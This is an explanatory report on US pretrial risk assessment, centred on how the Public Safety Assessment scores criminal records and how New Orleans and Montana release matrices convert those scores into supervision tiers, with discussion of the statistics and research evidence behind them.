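# Pretrial Risk Scores and Release Matrices: The Evidence Behind Their Recommendations

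## How pretrial release works and what a risk score is meant to add

Pretrial release is the freedom an accused person has between arrest and the end of the criminal case, whether by dismissal, guilty plea or verdict. Judges and magistrates across the United States set its terms, usually within days of the arrest and long before any finding of guilt. In *The Prevalence of Local Criminal Justice Practices* (June 2020), Lattimore, Tueller and colleagues put admissions to county and city jails at about 10.6 million a year and the average daily jail population at about 725,000.

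Many courts now give the judge a risk score at this point. The score estimates the chance that a person will miss a court date or be arrested again, based on their age, current charge and criminal history. A recommendation matrix, usually a grid that local officials draw up, then matches the score to a suggested form of release.

### From arrest to the judge's decision

APPR, a project that helps courts adopt the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), lists eight decision points in its *Guide to the Pretrial Decision Framework*, five of which come before the first court hearing. The order varies from place to place. Typically a police officer decides whether to stop someone, and then whether to take no action, refer the person to services, write a citation with a court date, or arrest the person and book them into jail. In many states, jail or pretrial staff may release some people right after booking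 under a standing court order that specifies who qualifies. If someone arrested without a warrant is still in custody, a judicial officer must find probable cause within 48 hours, barring an emergency. A prosecutor decides whether to file charges, and often changes them.

So by the first appearance, many people with the least serious cases have already left jail. This matters for the PSA because its developers built it for adults booked into jail, and APPR warns that nobody knows how well it works for people whom police never book.

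At the first appearance, the judge may have the arrest report, the criminal record, some information about the defendant's family, work and housing, and arguments from both sides. The opening essay in Federal Probation's *Special Issue on Advancing Evidence-Based Decision Making in Pretrial Services* (2024) lists heavy caseloads, too few dedicated staff and the short time between arrest and hearing as obstacles to a complete assessment.

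The judge then chooses among a handful of options, which Widgery (2020) describes in *The Statutory Framework of Pretrial Release* for the National Conference of State Legislatures. Release on recognizance (ROR) requires a promise to return to court, but no payment or supervision. An unsecured bond adds a sum that the person owes only if they miss court. Supervised release requires contact with pretrial staff and sometimes a curfew, drug testing or an electronic monitor. Money bail, or a secured bond, requires cash, property or a guarantor before the person can leave jail. If bail is $5,000, a commercial bond company that charges 10 percent keeps the $500 whatever happens, while a court that accepts a 10 percent deposit returns the $500, sometimes less a fee, if the person meets the conditions. The judge can also order detention, which keeps the person in jail until the case ends or circumstances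 change.

Money bail blurs the line between release and detention. A judge who sets bail at $5,000 has formally granted release, but a person without the $500 needed to post it stays in jail. APPR notes that judges typically do not know how much a person can afford, so nobody can predict who will get out. Federal law forbids financial conditions that result in detention. According to Widgery, every state still allowed secured bonds in November 2020. Petis (2026), a January slide deck from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, counted three states that had ended cash bail.

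### Two legal aims and one limit

A court cannot punish someone for an unproven crime, so restrictions before trial need another justification. R Street Institute's *10 Practical Ways to Improve State Bail Systems* (October 2026) names the two that American law accepts: getting the person back to court and, where the facts support it, protecting the public.

The older aim of bail is to ensure that defendants return to court. The Bail Reform Act of 1984 added public safety to federal bail law by letting judges detain people as dangerous even if they were likely to appear. A federal appeals court struck the provision down, but the Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *United States v. Salerno* (1987). It held that such detention is regulation, not punishment, citing the short list of serious charges it covers, the prompt hearing and the limits on how long it can last. By the mid-2000s, at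 least 44 states and the District of Columbia also had statutes that let courts consider community safety in bail decisions, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute.

The law sometimes lets a judge use a release condition to secure a defendant's return to court but not to prevent new crime. According to R Street Institute's *Navigating Bail Reform in America*, Wisconsin law as of late 2023 let judges use money conditions only to secure appearance unless the charge was a violent crime. For most charges there, a score for the risk of missed court dates was therefore relevant to the bail amount, but a score for the risk of rearrest was not.

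Judges must use the least restrictive conditions that will serve both aims, court appearance and public safety. Under the U.S. Code's *Release and Detention Pending Judicial Proceedings* (2024), a federal judge must order release on recognizance (ROR) or an unsecured bond unless that would not reasonably assure appearance or would endanger someone. The judge may add other conditions only if that test is not met, and must then choose the "least restrictive further condition, or combination of conditions" that will serve both aims. The 14 listed conditions include keeping a job, obeying a curfew and posting a bail bond. The judge may order detention only if no combination would be enough, and the government must support a finding of danger with clear and convincing evidence. Widgery found that nearly half the states and the District of Columbia had an express least-restrictive rule in 2020,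 and virtually all the others limited conditions to those that give reasonable assurance. The 2024 standards of NAPSA, the professional association of pretrial agencies, also start from a presumption of ROR.

Under this rule, the legal question is partly factual. If weekly reporting doesn't improve court attendance or safety, a judge can hardly call it necessary for either.

### What the score adds

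Federal judges must weigh the nature of the offence, the strength of the evidence, the danger that release would pose, and the person's history, including family ties, employment, money, health and past court appearances. States have similar lists, and for decades judges combined these factors by experience alone. In the early 1960s the Vera Institute, in New York, tried to build the first scale for predicting who would return to court.

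A modern tool fixes the weights in advance, so two people with the same record get the same score whichever judge they face. APPR's *About the Public Safety Assessment* explains that the PSA bases its estimates on how other people with the same or similar factors behaved on release. Each score is therefore a group rate, and a judge cannot learn from it whether a particular person will return to court. The PSA also covers much less than the statute. Its nine factors concern age, the current charge, criminal history and past court appearance, and leave out the strength of the evidence, family and work. The University of New Mexico Institute for Social Research's *Statewide Validation of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in New Mexico* (2025) therefore treats it as one consideration among several and not a substitute for case-by-case judgment.

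The PSA score does not come with a recommendation. Officials in each jurisdiction choose the recommendations when they write the matrix, and their choices can depart from the designers' advice. APPR's *Responsible Use of the Public Safety Assessment* says sites should never put detention or money conditions in the matrix. But the Pretrial Justice Institute's *Scan of Pretrial Practices* (2019), which covered 91 jurisdictions and a range of tools, found that half of the counties used their tool to set money bond.

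A recommendation thus reaches the accused person through a chain of separate steps, and each step can fail without the others.

| Link | What happens | Question it raises |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Staff or software collect age, charge and record | Are the records complete and correct? |
| Score | A fixed formula converts the facts into a number | Do people with higher scores miss court or face rearrest more often? |
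| Release tier | A matrix pairs the score, and sometimes the charge, with a set of conditions | Who drew the boundaries, and on what evidence? |
| Decision | A judge sees the recommendation and rules | Does the recommendation change the ruling? |
| Conditions | Pretrial staff carry out the order | Do people get the supervision that the judge ordered? |
| Outcome | The person returns to court or not, and faces a new arrest or not | Did the conditions cause the result? |

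People easily mistake evidence that a risk score is accurate for evidence that the release conditions based on it work. Suppose that, with no supervision, 40 of every 100 people with the highest score miss a court date, compared with 10 of every 100 with the lowest, so the score does predict missed dates. If the court then orders weekly check-ins for the people with the highest score and 40 of every 100 still miss a date, the score is as accurate as before but the check-ins have achieved nothing. Conversely, a text-message reminder might help everybody, in which case the court needs no score to decide who should get one.

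Few of the pretrial agencies contacted for The Appeal's *New Data Suggests Risk Assessment Tools Have Little Impact on Pretrial Incarceration* were tracking whether their tool raised release rates or reduced missed court dates and rearrests. The article drew on interviews with officials at 38 agencies and emails with 18 more.

### The statistical terms

The *base rate* is the share of a whole group that has the outcome. If 15 of 100 released people miss court, the base rate is 15 percent. A low base rate limits what any score can do. If 3 in 100 released people are arrested for a violent offence, and a score flags a group with three times that rate, 91 of every 100 flagged people will still not be arrested for one.

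*AUC* measures ranking as the chance that a randomly chosen person who failed had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not, with a tie counted as half. For example, if two people who missed court had scores of 4 and 2, and three who attended had scores of 1, 2 and 3, there are six pairs to compare. The person who missed court has the higher score in four pairs and ties in one, so the AUC is 4.5 divided by 6, or 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

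*Calibration* is how closely the forecast rate matches the actual rate. If a score of 4 stands for a 30 percent chance of missing court, the tool is well calibrated at that score when about 30 of every 100 released people with that score miss court. A tool can rank people well and still be badly calibrated, because doubling every forecast would change the calibration but leave the ranking, and therefore the AUC, the same.

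The data behind both measures have a gap called *selective labels*, because researchers see outcomes on release only for people whom judges released. If 100 people have the top score, a judge might release the 40 who seem most reliable. If 12 of those 40 miss court, the recorded rate is 30 percent. If half of the 60 in jail would have missed court if released, the true rate for the score is 42 percent, but it can't be calculated from court records.

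A *randomised trial* assigns release conditions by lottery, so the groups start out alike on average. Without random assignment, people under strict conditions differ from people under light ones to begin with. If 20 percent of 500 people without supervision miss court and 17 percent of 500 with it do, the estimated effect of supervision is a reduction of 3 percentage points. Groups of that size can easily differ by 3 points through chance, but with 5,000 people in each group, chance would be an unlikely explanation for the same gap.

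When researchers can't assign people to a programme by lottery, they can sometimes use a score cutoff instead. *Regression discontinuity* compares people just below and just above the cutoff. If a programme takes people with 10 points or more, and 22 percent of those with 9 points miss court against 18 percent of those with 10, the estimated effect is a drop of roughly 4 percentage points. This estimate is valid only if risk changes little from one point to the next and nothing else changes at the cutoff. The method works far better with a finely graded scale than with a six-step one, and it measures the effect only for people near the cutoff.

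### Which tools courts use

Counts of pretrial risk tools vary widely depending on who compiles them. The broadest inventory comes from 2019–20 research for *National Tools*, a project of Media Mobilizing Project, an advocacy group critical of the tools.

| Tool | Reach in 2019–20 | Residents of those places |
|---|---|---|
| Public Safety Assessment (PSA) | 5 states and 59 counties | 56.3 million |
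| Ohio's pretrial tool (ORAS-PAT) | 5 states and 48 counties | 31.4 million |
| Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument (VPRAI) | 43 counties | 19.9 million |
| Revised Virginia instrument (VPRAI-R) | 1 state and 16 counties | 14.3 million |
| COMPAS | 11 counties | 4.3 million |

The group also found 11 states with their own tools and 49 counties with local ones, and estimated that over 60 percent of Americans lived somewhere that used a tool. The PSA has since spread to jurisdictions in 26 states, Federal Probation reported in September 2024. Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah use it statewide, and APPR puts the total number of PSA assessments at hundreds of thousands a year. Federal pretrial officers use their own instrument, the Pretrial Risk Assessment (PTRA), which reached full use around 2011.

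Counties in other states also use Virginia's tool, the VPRAI. Of the 11 North Carolina counties that named their tool in a June 2024 survey for UNC School of Government's *Pretrial Risk Assessments in North Carolina*, four used the VPRAI or its revision. California's courts use several tools, so two counties can score the same record with different formulas. The Judicial Council of California's *Pretrial Release* page collects validation studies of the PSA, both versions of the VPRAI, and Ohio's tool.

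The number of courts that use any tool is less certain. Lattimore and colleagues surveyed a nationally representative sample of counties with at least 25,000 people in spring 2019 and estimated that 48 percent had pretrial risk assessment in place. Among counties with more than 500,000 people, 72 percent had it or were working on it. The survey counted a county as a user if any one official there said so, which may inflate the estimate. Another 17 percent of counties answered "don't know". The Pretrial Justice Institute's estimate from the same year is higher, at two in three counties, but part of its sample was a convenience sample. The newest count, by Petis in January 2026, concerns state law and lists pretrial risk assessment in 23 states besides Hawaii, which also has it.

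The Montana Office of Court Administrator's *Missoula* (2026) reports 1,185 PSAs completed in one county during 2025. Of the 910 defendants whose cases closed that year, 827, or 91 percent, had left jail before their cases ended. Because release is so common, the recommendation has more to do with the conditions of release than with whether a person gets out.

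## How the PSA turns a criminal record into scores

Courts can score the PSA using only official records, without an interview, and the calculation involves no discretion. Utah Courts' *Frequently Asked Questions*, which dates from the tool's introduction there, says the score is calculated automatically at jail booking and reaches the judge within 24 hours of the arrest.

### Points and conversions

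Earlier tools that used data from several jurisdictions all combined the risk of missed court dates and the risk of rearrest into one number, according to *Criminal Justice Data Used to Develop the Public Safety Assessment*. The PSA produces a failure to appear (FTA) score, a new criminal arrest (NCA) score, and a separate warning about violent arrests. The points below come from APPR's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020).

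| Factor | FTA points | NCA points | Violence points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Aged 22 or younger at arrest | – | 2 | – |
| 2. Current charge is violent | – | – | 2, or 3 if aged 20 or younger |
| 3. Another charge pending at arrest | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 4. Prior misdemeanour conviction | 1* | 1 | 1* |
| 5. Prior felony conviction | 1* | 1 | 1* |
| 6. Prior violent convictions | – | 1 for one or two, 2 for three or more | 1 for one or two, 2 for three or more |
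| 7. Missed pretrial court dates in the past two years | 2 for one, 4 for two or more | 1 for one, 2 for two or more | – |
| 8. Missed pretrial court date more than two years ago | 1 | – | – |
| 9. Prior sentence of 14 days or more in jail or prison | – | 2 | – |
| Maximum | 7 | 13 | 7 |

*One point in all, even if the person has both kinds of conviction.

A second table converts each total to a scale of 1 to 6. The judge sees the FTA and NCA scores as numbers, but the violence score only as a flag, which appears at 4 or higher. *PSA Scoring Grids*, from the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL), has the same points and cut-offs.

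| Score | FTA points | NCA points | Violence points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0–1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1–2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 3–4 | 3 |
| 4 | 3–4 | 5–6 | 4 (flag) |
| 5 | 5–6 | 7–8 | 5 (flag) |
| 6 | 7 | 9–13 | 6–7 (flag) |

A person who has never missed court can get at most two FTA points, so they cannot score above 3 on that scale. The NCA scale depends less on convictions than its name might suggest. A 22-year-old with no convictions but with a pending charge and two recent missed court dates gets seven points, for a score of 5. The violence flag never appears for someone with no convictions and no other pending charge. A 19-year-old with a clean record who is accused of murder gets three violence points, one fewer than the flag requires.

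Under APPR's *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022), staff ignore juvenile records but count traffic offences that could bring a jail term. They score a past sentence by the length imposed, so a 20-day sentence counts even if the person served 10 days, and three 10-day sentences imposed on the same day are not added together to make 30. Two violent convictions from a single incident count as two.

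### One person's scores

Police arrest a hypothetical 22-year-old for a non-violent offence while another charge is pending. The defendant's record shows one misdemeanour conviction, which did not lead to a sentence of 14 days or more, and one court date missed last year.

| Fact | FTA points | NCA points | Violence points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 | – | 2 | – |
| Non-violent charge | – | – | 0 |
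| Pending charge | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| One misdemeanour conviction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One missed date last year | 2 | 1 | – |
| Total | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Result | FTA score 4 | NCA score 5 | No flag |

The pending charge raises the NCA score the most. Without it, the NCA total would fall to 4 and the score to 3, although the FTA score would stay at 4. At 23, the same person would have an NCA score of 4. If the old misdemeanour had brought a 14-day sentence, the NCA score would be 6. If the new charge were violent, the flag would appear, but the other two scores would not change.

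### How the developers chose the factors

The Laura and John Arnold Foundation, a philanthropy now called Arnold Ventures, hired researchers Marie VanNostrand and Christopher Lowenkamp to create the PSA. They developed it from 2011 to 2013, according to a 2019 Stanford Law School factsheet that Arnold Ventures reviewed.

They used nine datasets that other researchers had already used to build or check pretrial tools. Seven came from Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Kentucky, Maine, Ohio and Virginia and covered 189 counties and cities, 120 of them in Kentucky. The other two came from the federal courts and covered all 94 federal districts. The total is 283 places, which APPR describes as "roughly 300 jurisdictions". Arizona, New Jersey and Utah, which later adopted the tool statewide, contributed only federal cases.

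The nine datasets held 1,515,051 cases, from October 2001 to December 2011. The team kept only the 746,525 in which the defendant had spent some time on release, so the sample had the selective labels problem from the start. The outcomes also reflect whatever conditions judges had imposed, so they don't show how people would behave with no conditions.

The data contained 960 candidate factors, including drug use, mental health, employment and housing. The researchers combined results across the datasets, tested each factor alone, and then tested the factors together to see which still mattered when the others were included. Nine factors remained. For these, the rates of missed court and rearrest were at least "5 percent" higher when the factor was present, and the rate of violent arrest nearly doubled. The development document does not specify whether "5 percent" means 5 percentage points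 (from 20 in 100 to 25) or a twentieth (from 20 to 21).

Lowenkamp told the Stanford team that the developers derived the points by rounding odds ratios. Odds are the number of people who fail divided by the number who do not. Suppose 20 of every 100 people without a pending charge are rearrested, giving odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. If 43 of every 100 people with a pending charge are rearrested, their odds are 43 to 57, or about 0.75. The odds ratio is about 3, so the factor might be worth three points. Logistic regression, the statistical model behind such ratios, multiplies them together, whereas the PSA adds points. Lowenkamp justified this simplification as easier to score and more likely to carry over to new places.

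The factsheet gives the failure rates in the development data, on the scales as the researchers first built them.

| Score | Missed court | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 1.3% |
| 2 | 15% | 15% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 20% | 23% | 3.9% |
| 4 | 31% | 30% | 4.3% |
| 5 | 35% | 48% | 6.1% |
| 6 | 40% | 55% | 11.1% |

On these figures, 31 percent of people with the invented defendant's FTA score missed court, and 48 percent of people with his or her NCA score were rearrested. Local validation is needed to show whether these rates hold in a given county today. The violence flag is coarse, and a judge who sees only the flag cannot tell a score of 4 from a 6. In the violence column, the rate was 3.9 percent just below the cut-off, 4.3 percent just above it, and 11.1 percent at the top of the scale.

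The factors, points and conversions are public, so anyone can recompute a person's scores. Rebuilding the tool would be harder, because neither the development document nor the factsheet gives the regression results or the unrounded odds ratios. The developers calculated AUCs on the training data, but the factsheet omits them. Those AUCs would overstate the tool's accuracy anyway, because the researchers had fitted it to the same cases. Accounts of the first outside check also differ. Stanford's factsheet describes historical data from one state and one major city, while APPR describes more than 500,000 cases from multiple jurisdictions. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Public Safety Assessment (PSA)*, a federal profile of the tool, lists it as proprietary, although courts can use it for free if they agree to its terms.

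### Why records and not interviews

The developers had data from both interviews and official records, and they reported that adding the interview factors did not improve prediction for any of the three outcomes. This conclusion rests on their own summary and concerns only prediction. A judge may still want to know that someone has just started a job or entered treatment.

Cost was another reason to avoid interviews. Gouldin (2018) explains in *Defining Flight Risk*, a law review article, that many courts had not adopted a risk tool because of the price of running one, and that the foundation designed the PSA to be cheap. Interviewing requires a trained person for every arrest, often within hours. The scoring manual now forbids staff to use anything the defendant tells them, even when it would help.

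Gouldin also notes that lawmakers who wrote risk factors into bail statutes looked for causes of non-appearance, such as a reason to flee or a lack of family ties, while tool developers look for anything correlated with it. A correlate can rank people well but give a judge little to act on, because no release condition can change someone's age or erase an old conviction. A criminal record is also not a neutral measure of conduct. Gouldin argues that people in heavily policed neighbourhoods collect convictions for misdemeanours that go unnoticed in richer ones, and that poorer people miss court because they lack transport or childcare or can't leave work.

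### What counts as a missed court date

Under the PSA's 2022 manual, a failure to appear means that a person missed at least one hearing before the case ended and the court responded with a warrant, a capias (an order for arrest), a summons or something similar. Staff do not count a missed hearing if the court took no action.

The definition makes the score partly a measure of local practice. Suppose two people in different counties forget a morning hearing and come in the next day. In one county, the judge issues a warrant at once. In the other, staff phone the person and rebook the hearing without a formal order. The first person has two more FTA points for the next two years, and the second has none. Gouldin reports that some courts do record a failure only after trying to reach the person. The same rule defines both the past failures that earn points and the future failures that researchers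 count, so a court that issues warrants readily will produce higher scores and higher failure rates from identical behaviour.

Staff count a missed court date whatever the reason, even if the defendant says they were in hospital or the court has no proof that the summons arrived. Staff may explain the circumstances to the judge, but they may not change the score. The main exceptions are when records show the person was in jail or prison at the time, when the court withdrew the warrant the same day (the next morning is too late), and when a court later vacated or expunged the case.

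The scoring rules have also changed. An older rule sheet, *Public Safety Assessment Risk Factor and Outcome Definitions*, counted a missed hearing as a failure to appear only if the court issued a bench warrant or capias, so a missed hearing that led to a summons didn't count. It also treated the original charge as "pending" whenever police arrested someone on a warrant for missing court. The 2022 manual treats it as pending only if prosecutors charge the absence as a new crime. For a 30-year-old with no record who misses one hearing on a first charge and is then arrested on the warrant, the older rule gives a failure-to-appear score of 4 and a new-criminal-activity score of 3, while the newer rule gives 3 and 2. When APPR announced the new edition, *PSA Scoring Manual* (2022), it let courts that had already validated the tool keep the previous edition's rules, from April 2020, so courts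 may differ on such points.

Longer cases are also more likely to produce a failure to appear, because one missed hearing is enough. If someone has a 5 percent chance of missing any given hearing, the chance of missing at least one is 14 percent over three hearings and 40 percent over ten. Defendants often have little control over how many hearings their case has. *Systemic Failure to Appear in Court*, by Graef, Mayson and colleagues, found that in Philadelphia between 2010 and 2020, an essential witness or private lawyer missed at least one hearing in 53 percent of cases, while defendants did so in 19 percent. When a police officer doesn't turn up and the judge postpones the hearing, the defendant has another hearing they could miss, and the PSA counts only the defendant's absences.

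### Flight, hiding and forgetting

Gouldin mainly objects that this definition merges different kinds of behaviour. She separates people who leave the jurisdiction (true flight) from those who stay but keep hiding from the court (local absconding). She calls the rest low-cost non-appearance. These people forgot the date, fell ill, couldn't find childcare or feared a fine they couldn't pay. Some stayed away deliberately, for instance to keep a job, but a court can find them easily and bring them back cheaply.

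The distinction matters because a judge can take a passport from someone likely to flee, but that does nothing for someone who loses track of dates, who may be helped by a reminder that won't move someone in hiding. Gouldin cites a test in Coconino County, Arizona, where 25 percent of people without a reminder missed court, compared with 6 percent of those a caller reached in person. The gap overstates the effect, since people who answer the phone are probably easier to get to court. But even people who only had a message left with an answering service missed court slightly less often, at 21 percent.

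The FTA score can rank defendants in an order few judges would accept. A wealthy 45-year-old with no record who faces a large fraud charge and owns a house abroad scores 1. A cleaner who missed two hearings last year on a driving charge punishable by jail, because they clashed with work shifts, scores at least 4. Yet Gouldin expects true flight to be more common among wealthier people, because fleeing is expensive.

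The difference between fleeing and missing court matters under some laws. When Utah introduced the PSA, its statute let judges hold certain felony defendants without bail on clear and convincing evidence that they were "likely to flee the jurisdiction of the court". A high failure-to-appear (FTA) score is poor evidence of that, since most of the absences it predicts may not involve flight.

Gouldin gives two unflattering reasons why developers use the broad measure. Court attendance data are cheap, and a broad category is easier to predict, which makes a tool look more successful. The second reason is also the best defence of the practice, because flight is rare and court records seldom separate it from other absences, so a tool for predicting it would have few cases to learn from. Gouldin accepts that narrower categories would be harder to predict, but thinks they would be useful enough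 to justify the difficulty. She also grants that every missed hearing wastes the time of judges, lawyers and court staff, so courts have some reason to care about all absences.

The Pretrial Justice Institute's *The Case Against Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (2020) also criticises tools for estimating failure to appear and ignoring flight, but argues that even a tool redesigned for wilful flight could not predict it accurately enough to justify restricting anyone's liberty. If so, neither the present score nor a better flight score is justified. The institute's later report, *Unpacking Willful Flight*, instead considers asking judges to apply a wilful-flight standard at the first bail hearing.

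Defenders' published arguments mostly address issues other than the definitional problem. *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments*, by Desmarais, Monahan and Austin, answers the charge that the tools increase detention and racial disparities. APPR's reply to the definitional problem is that every court should use the definitions behind the original research, so that the scores keep their meaning, and that staff should tell the judge about extenuating circumstances. That is reasonable if the court uses the score to decide who needs a phone call or a lift, but much weaker if the score is used to justify a curfew or a jail cell, because then why the person missed court matters a great deal.

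In *Keeping Up Appearances*, Gouldin (2024) has since turned to the more basic question of whether courts should expect perfect attendance, given how rigidly they schedule hearings.

### The missing charge

The FTA and NCA scores do not take the current charge into account. Three people with the same age and record receive the same two scores even if one is charged with shoplifting, another with burglary and the third with murder, though most judges would treat them very differently.

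Only the violence flag uses the charge, and only to check whether the offence is on the local list of violent offences. Under the older definitions, a misdemeanour domestic assault adds the same two points as murder, while a threat adds none. Staff start from the police charge at booking. Under the manual, they should update the score if prosecutors later change a violent charge to a non-violent one, or the reverse, but not if prosecutors only reduce its seriousness.

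Local officials can include the charge when they write the matrix, which gives police charging decisions more weight. Lum, Boudin and Price (2020) found in *The impact of overbooking on a pre-trial risk assessment tool* that booking charges that never led to a conviction had raised the recommended level of supervision in about 27 percent of the San Francisco cases they studied.

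## How scores become a recommended release tier

Two people who each have an FTA score of 4 and an NCA score of 5 will get different recommendations if police arrest one in New Orleans and the other in Montana. In New Orleans, the recommendation is intensive supervision, with two face-to-face meetings a month. In Montana, it is one check-in a month, which can be a phone call. Both places calculate the scores the same way, but local officials wrote different matrices.

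### The New Orleans grid

New Orleans launched the PSA in July 2018, after planning it with partners including the Louisiana Supreme Court, the criminal district court, the public defenders and the Vera Institute. The grid below comes from the city's undated summary, *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model*. The Roman numeral in each cell is the release tier, which the city calls a Risk Level.

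| | NCA 1 | NCA 2 | NCA 3 | NCA 4 | NCA 5 | NCA 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FTA 1** | I | I | – | – | – | – |
| **FTA 2** | I | I | II | III | IV | – |
| **FTA 3** | – | II | II | III | IV | V |
| **FTA 4** | – | II | III | IV | IV | V |
| **FTA 5** | – | III | III | IV | V | V |
| **FTA 6** | – | – | – | V | V | V |

The blank cells are combinations that the PSA's points cannot produce. An FTA score of 1 requires no convictions, no pending charge and no missed court dates. A defendant with that record can get NCA points only for being young, so the NCA score cannot exceed 2. An FTA score of 6 requires a pending charge, a conviction and at least two recent missed court dates. Those facts alone add six NCA points, so the NCA score is at least 4.

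A second table lists what each tier involves. Everyone gets a text message 48 hours before a court date.

| Tier | Recommendation | Face-to-face contact | Phone contact | Checks for new arrests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Release, no supervision | None | None | None |
| II | Release, administrative supervision | Initial meeting | Monthly | Monthly |
| III | Release, standard supervision | Monthly | Monthly | Monthly |
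| IV | Release, intensive supervision | Twice a month | Twice a month | Monthly |
| V | Detention hearing; maximum supervision if released | At least three times a month | Twice a month | Monthly |

The hypothetical 22-year-old, with an FTA score of 4 and an NCA score of 5, falls in Level IV, and would still do so at 23. Without the pending charge, the same person would fall in Level III. With the charge still pending, a 14-day sentence for the old misdemeanour would lead to a recommendation for a detention hearing.

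The city then raises the tier by one level for any defendant with a violence flag. The 22-year-old has no flag, but a violent charge would add one and raise the tier from Level IV to Level V.

So the recommendation can depend heavily on which offences a jurisdiction lists as violent. The *Bernalillo County Public Safety Assessment Review July 2017 to March 2022* reports that this New Mexico county treats all arson charges as violent. If the 22-year-old were charged with arson, a list like Bernalillo's would mean a detention hearing under the New Orleans rule, while a list without arson would mean two meetings a month.

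The name "Risk Level" obscures the committee's role in setting the tiers. Under the rules for using the PSA, staff must report the FTA and NCA scores separately and never merge them. A matrix does not add the scores together, but it does reduce them to a single tier, which a reader can easily mistake for a measurement. Perlstein (2019), reporting for the New Orleans television station WWL, described suspects as having "risk scores" on a 1-to-5 scale. The PSA has no such scale, and the five levels are the city's choices about how to respond.

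### How a committee fills in the cells

APPR's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* makes a local policy team, or one of its subcommittees, responsible for designing the matrix. The team should include judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers, pretrial and jail staff, court administrators, police and victim services. Members may start with a list of the area's pretrial services and some example matrices. APPR's *High-Fidelity Implementation of the Public Safety Assessment* describes two examples, one for a place with moderate resources and one for a place with fewer.

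The team agrees on a tier for each pair of scores in the grid, with a typical person in mind. It then writes the conditions for each tier, starting with the lowest, which is equivalent to ROR. Finally, it decides whether to add advice about particular charges. APPR calls the results "presumptive" conditions rather than "recommendations" because a judge who knows more about the person may order something else.

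The law gives the team general guidance, but no statute specifies whether monthly check-ins should begin at an NCA score of 3 or 4. *Best Practices in Pretrial* (Alsdorf and Ireland, 2021), an APPR briefing for officials in Dane County, Wisconsin, cites the Supreme Court's view that detention before trial is the "carefully limited exception". The least-restrictive rule similarly favours few or no conditions for people who are likely to succeed on release.

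Local resources determine much of which conditions a matrix assigns to each cell. Suppose 60 people a month fall in the New Orleans cell for FTA 4 and NCA 5. Moving the cell from Level IV to Level III would save 60 meetings and 60 phone calls for each month that the group remained on release. The Montana Judicial Branch's *Montana Pretrial Release Conditions Matrix* (2026) states in a footnote that its conditions reflect how members of the state's advisory committee "have allocated pretrial resources". That is a sensible way to run a service, but it fits poorly with the legal test. Whether a person needs weekly meetings to get to court doesn't depend on whether the county can afford them, and a county's ability to pay is no reason to impose them on someone who doesn't need them.

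The team also needs to know how often people with each score succeed, but at first it has no local figures. APPR suggests using results from the places where researchers developed and validated the PSA. Its template lists these results beside the scores, and its slides combine about 750,000 development cases with 500,000 validation cases. At a score of 1 on either scale, the success rate is roughly 90 percent.

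Montana has since replaced these rates with its own. The Montana Pretrial Advisory Committee's *Montana Pretrial Release Guide* (2021) lists the original sites' rates beside Montana's for cases closed from September 2018 to August 2021. The 2026 matrix covers cases closed from 2023 to 2025. Each figure is a percentage of released people. "Appeared" means the court issued no warrant for a missed court date.

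| Score | Appeared: original sites | Appeared: Montana 2018–21 | Appeared: Montana 2023–25 | No new arrest: original sites | No new arrest: Montana 2018–21 | No new arrest: Montana 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89 | 93 | 93 | 93 | 93 | 90 |
| 2 | 85 | 91 | 90 | 85 | 87 | 82 |
| 3 | 81 | 86 | 84 | 78 | 80 | 75 |
| 4 | 73 | 79 | 70 | 68 | 75 | 62 |
| 5 | 69 | 73 | 53 | 55 | 67 | 57 |
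| 6 | 65 | 65 | 49 | 47 | 65 | 46 |

Success rates fell sharply at the higher scores. Some of the change may come from the pandemic, which fell within the earlier period and disrupted both court hearings and policing. Despite the new rates, all 25 cells in Montana's grid have the same tier in 2026 as in 2021. The committee may have had good reasons to leave them unchanged.

Each of these rates covers a whole row or column of the grid, but the committee has to choose a tier for each cell. For FTA 4 and NCA 5, the original sites' rates imply a 27 percent chance of missing court and a 45 percent chance of a new arrest. Even if both rates held exactly for people in that cell, the chance of at least one of the two could be anywhere from 45 to 72 percent, depending on how often both happen to the same person.

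### What the research can and cannot settle

APPR's guide also gives the team a short summary of research on release conditions. Most of it helps the team choose conditions, but very little helps them set the boundaries between tiers.

| Finding in the guide | Does it help place a cutoff? |
|---|---|
| Reminders improve court appearance by about 30 to 50 percent | No. APPR recommends reminders at every tier |
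| In two studies, monitoring improved appearance most among people at moderate or higher risk | Partly. It supports a line somewhere above low risk, but does not identify a score |
| In two studies, monitoring had no effect or a harmful one among people at low risk | Partly. It is a reason to keep the lowest scores free of supervision |
| Studies have not found that monitoring reduces arrests, except one that found a benefit after 180 days or more | Yes, as a warning against raising supervision because of the NCA score alone |
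| Secured money conditions improve neither appearance nor safety, and unsecured bonds do as well for appearance | No. It is a reason to leave money out |
| The risk principle "appears to apply" before trial | Partly. It gives a direction but no boundary |

The guide presumably means that reminders cut missed court dates by 30 to 50 percent. If 80 of every 100 people already come to court, attendance couldn't rise by 30 percent, because that would mean 104 of every 100.

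The finding on arrests is the hardest to reconcile with the matrix. At an FTA score of 4, the New Orleans tier rises from II to IV as the NCA score goes from 2 to 5. Contact increases from one initial meeting and a monthly call to two meetings and two calls a month. The guide's own summary gives little reason to expect the additional contact to prevent arrests.

Montana requires monthly check-ins for a person with an FTA score of 2 and an NCA score of 4, but none for a person with an FTA score of 4 and an NCA score of 3. In 2023–25, 90 percent of people with an FTA score of 2 appeared in court, compared with 70 percent of those with a score of 4. If check-ins work mainly by getting people to court, Montana requires them of the person who needs them less. The grid makes more sense if the committee had another reason to want closer contact with people at risk of arrest, such as reassuring judges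 or learning of new charges sooner.

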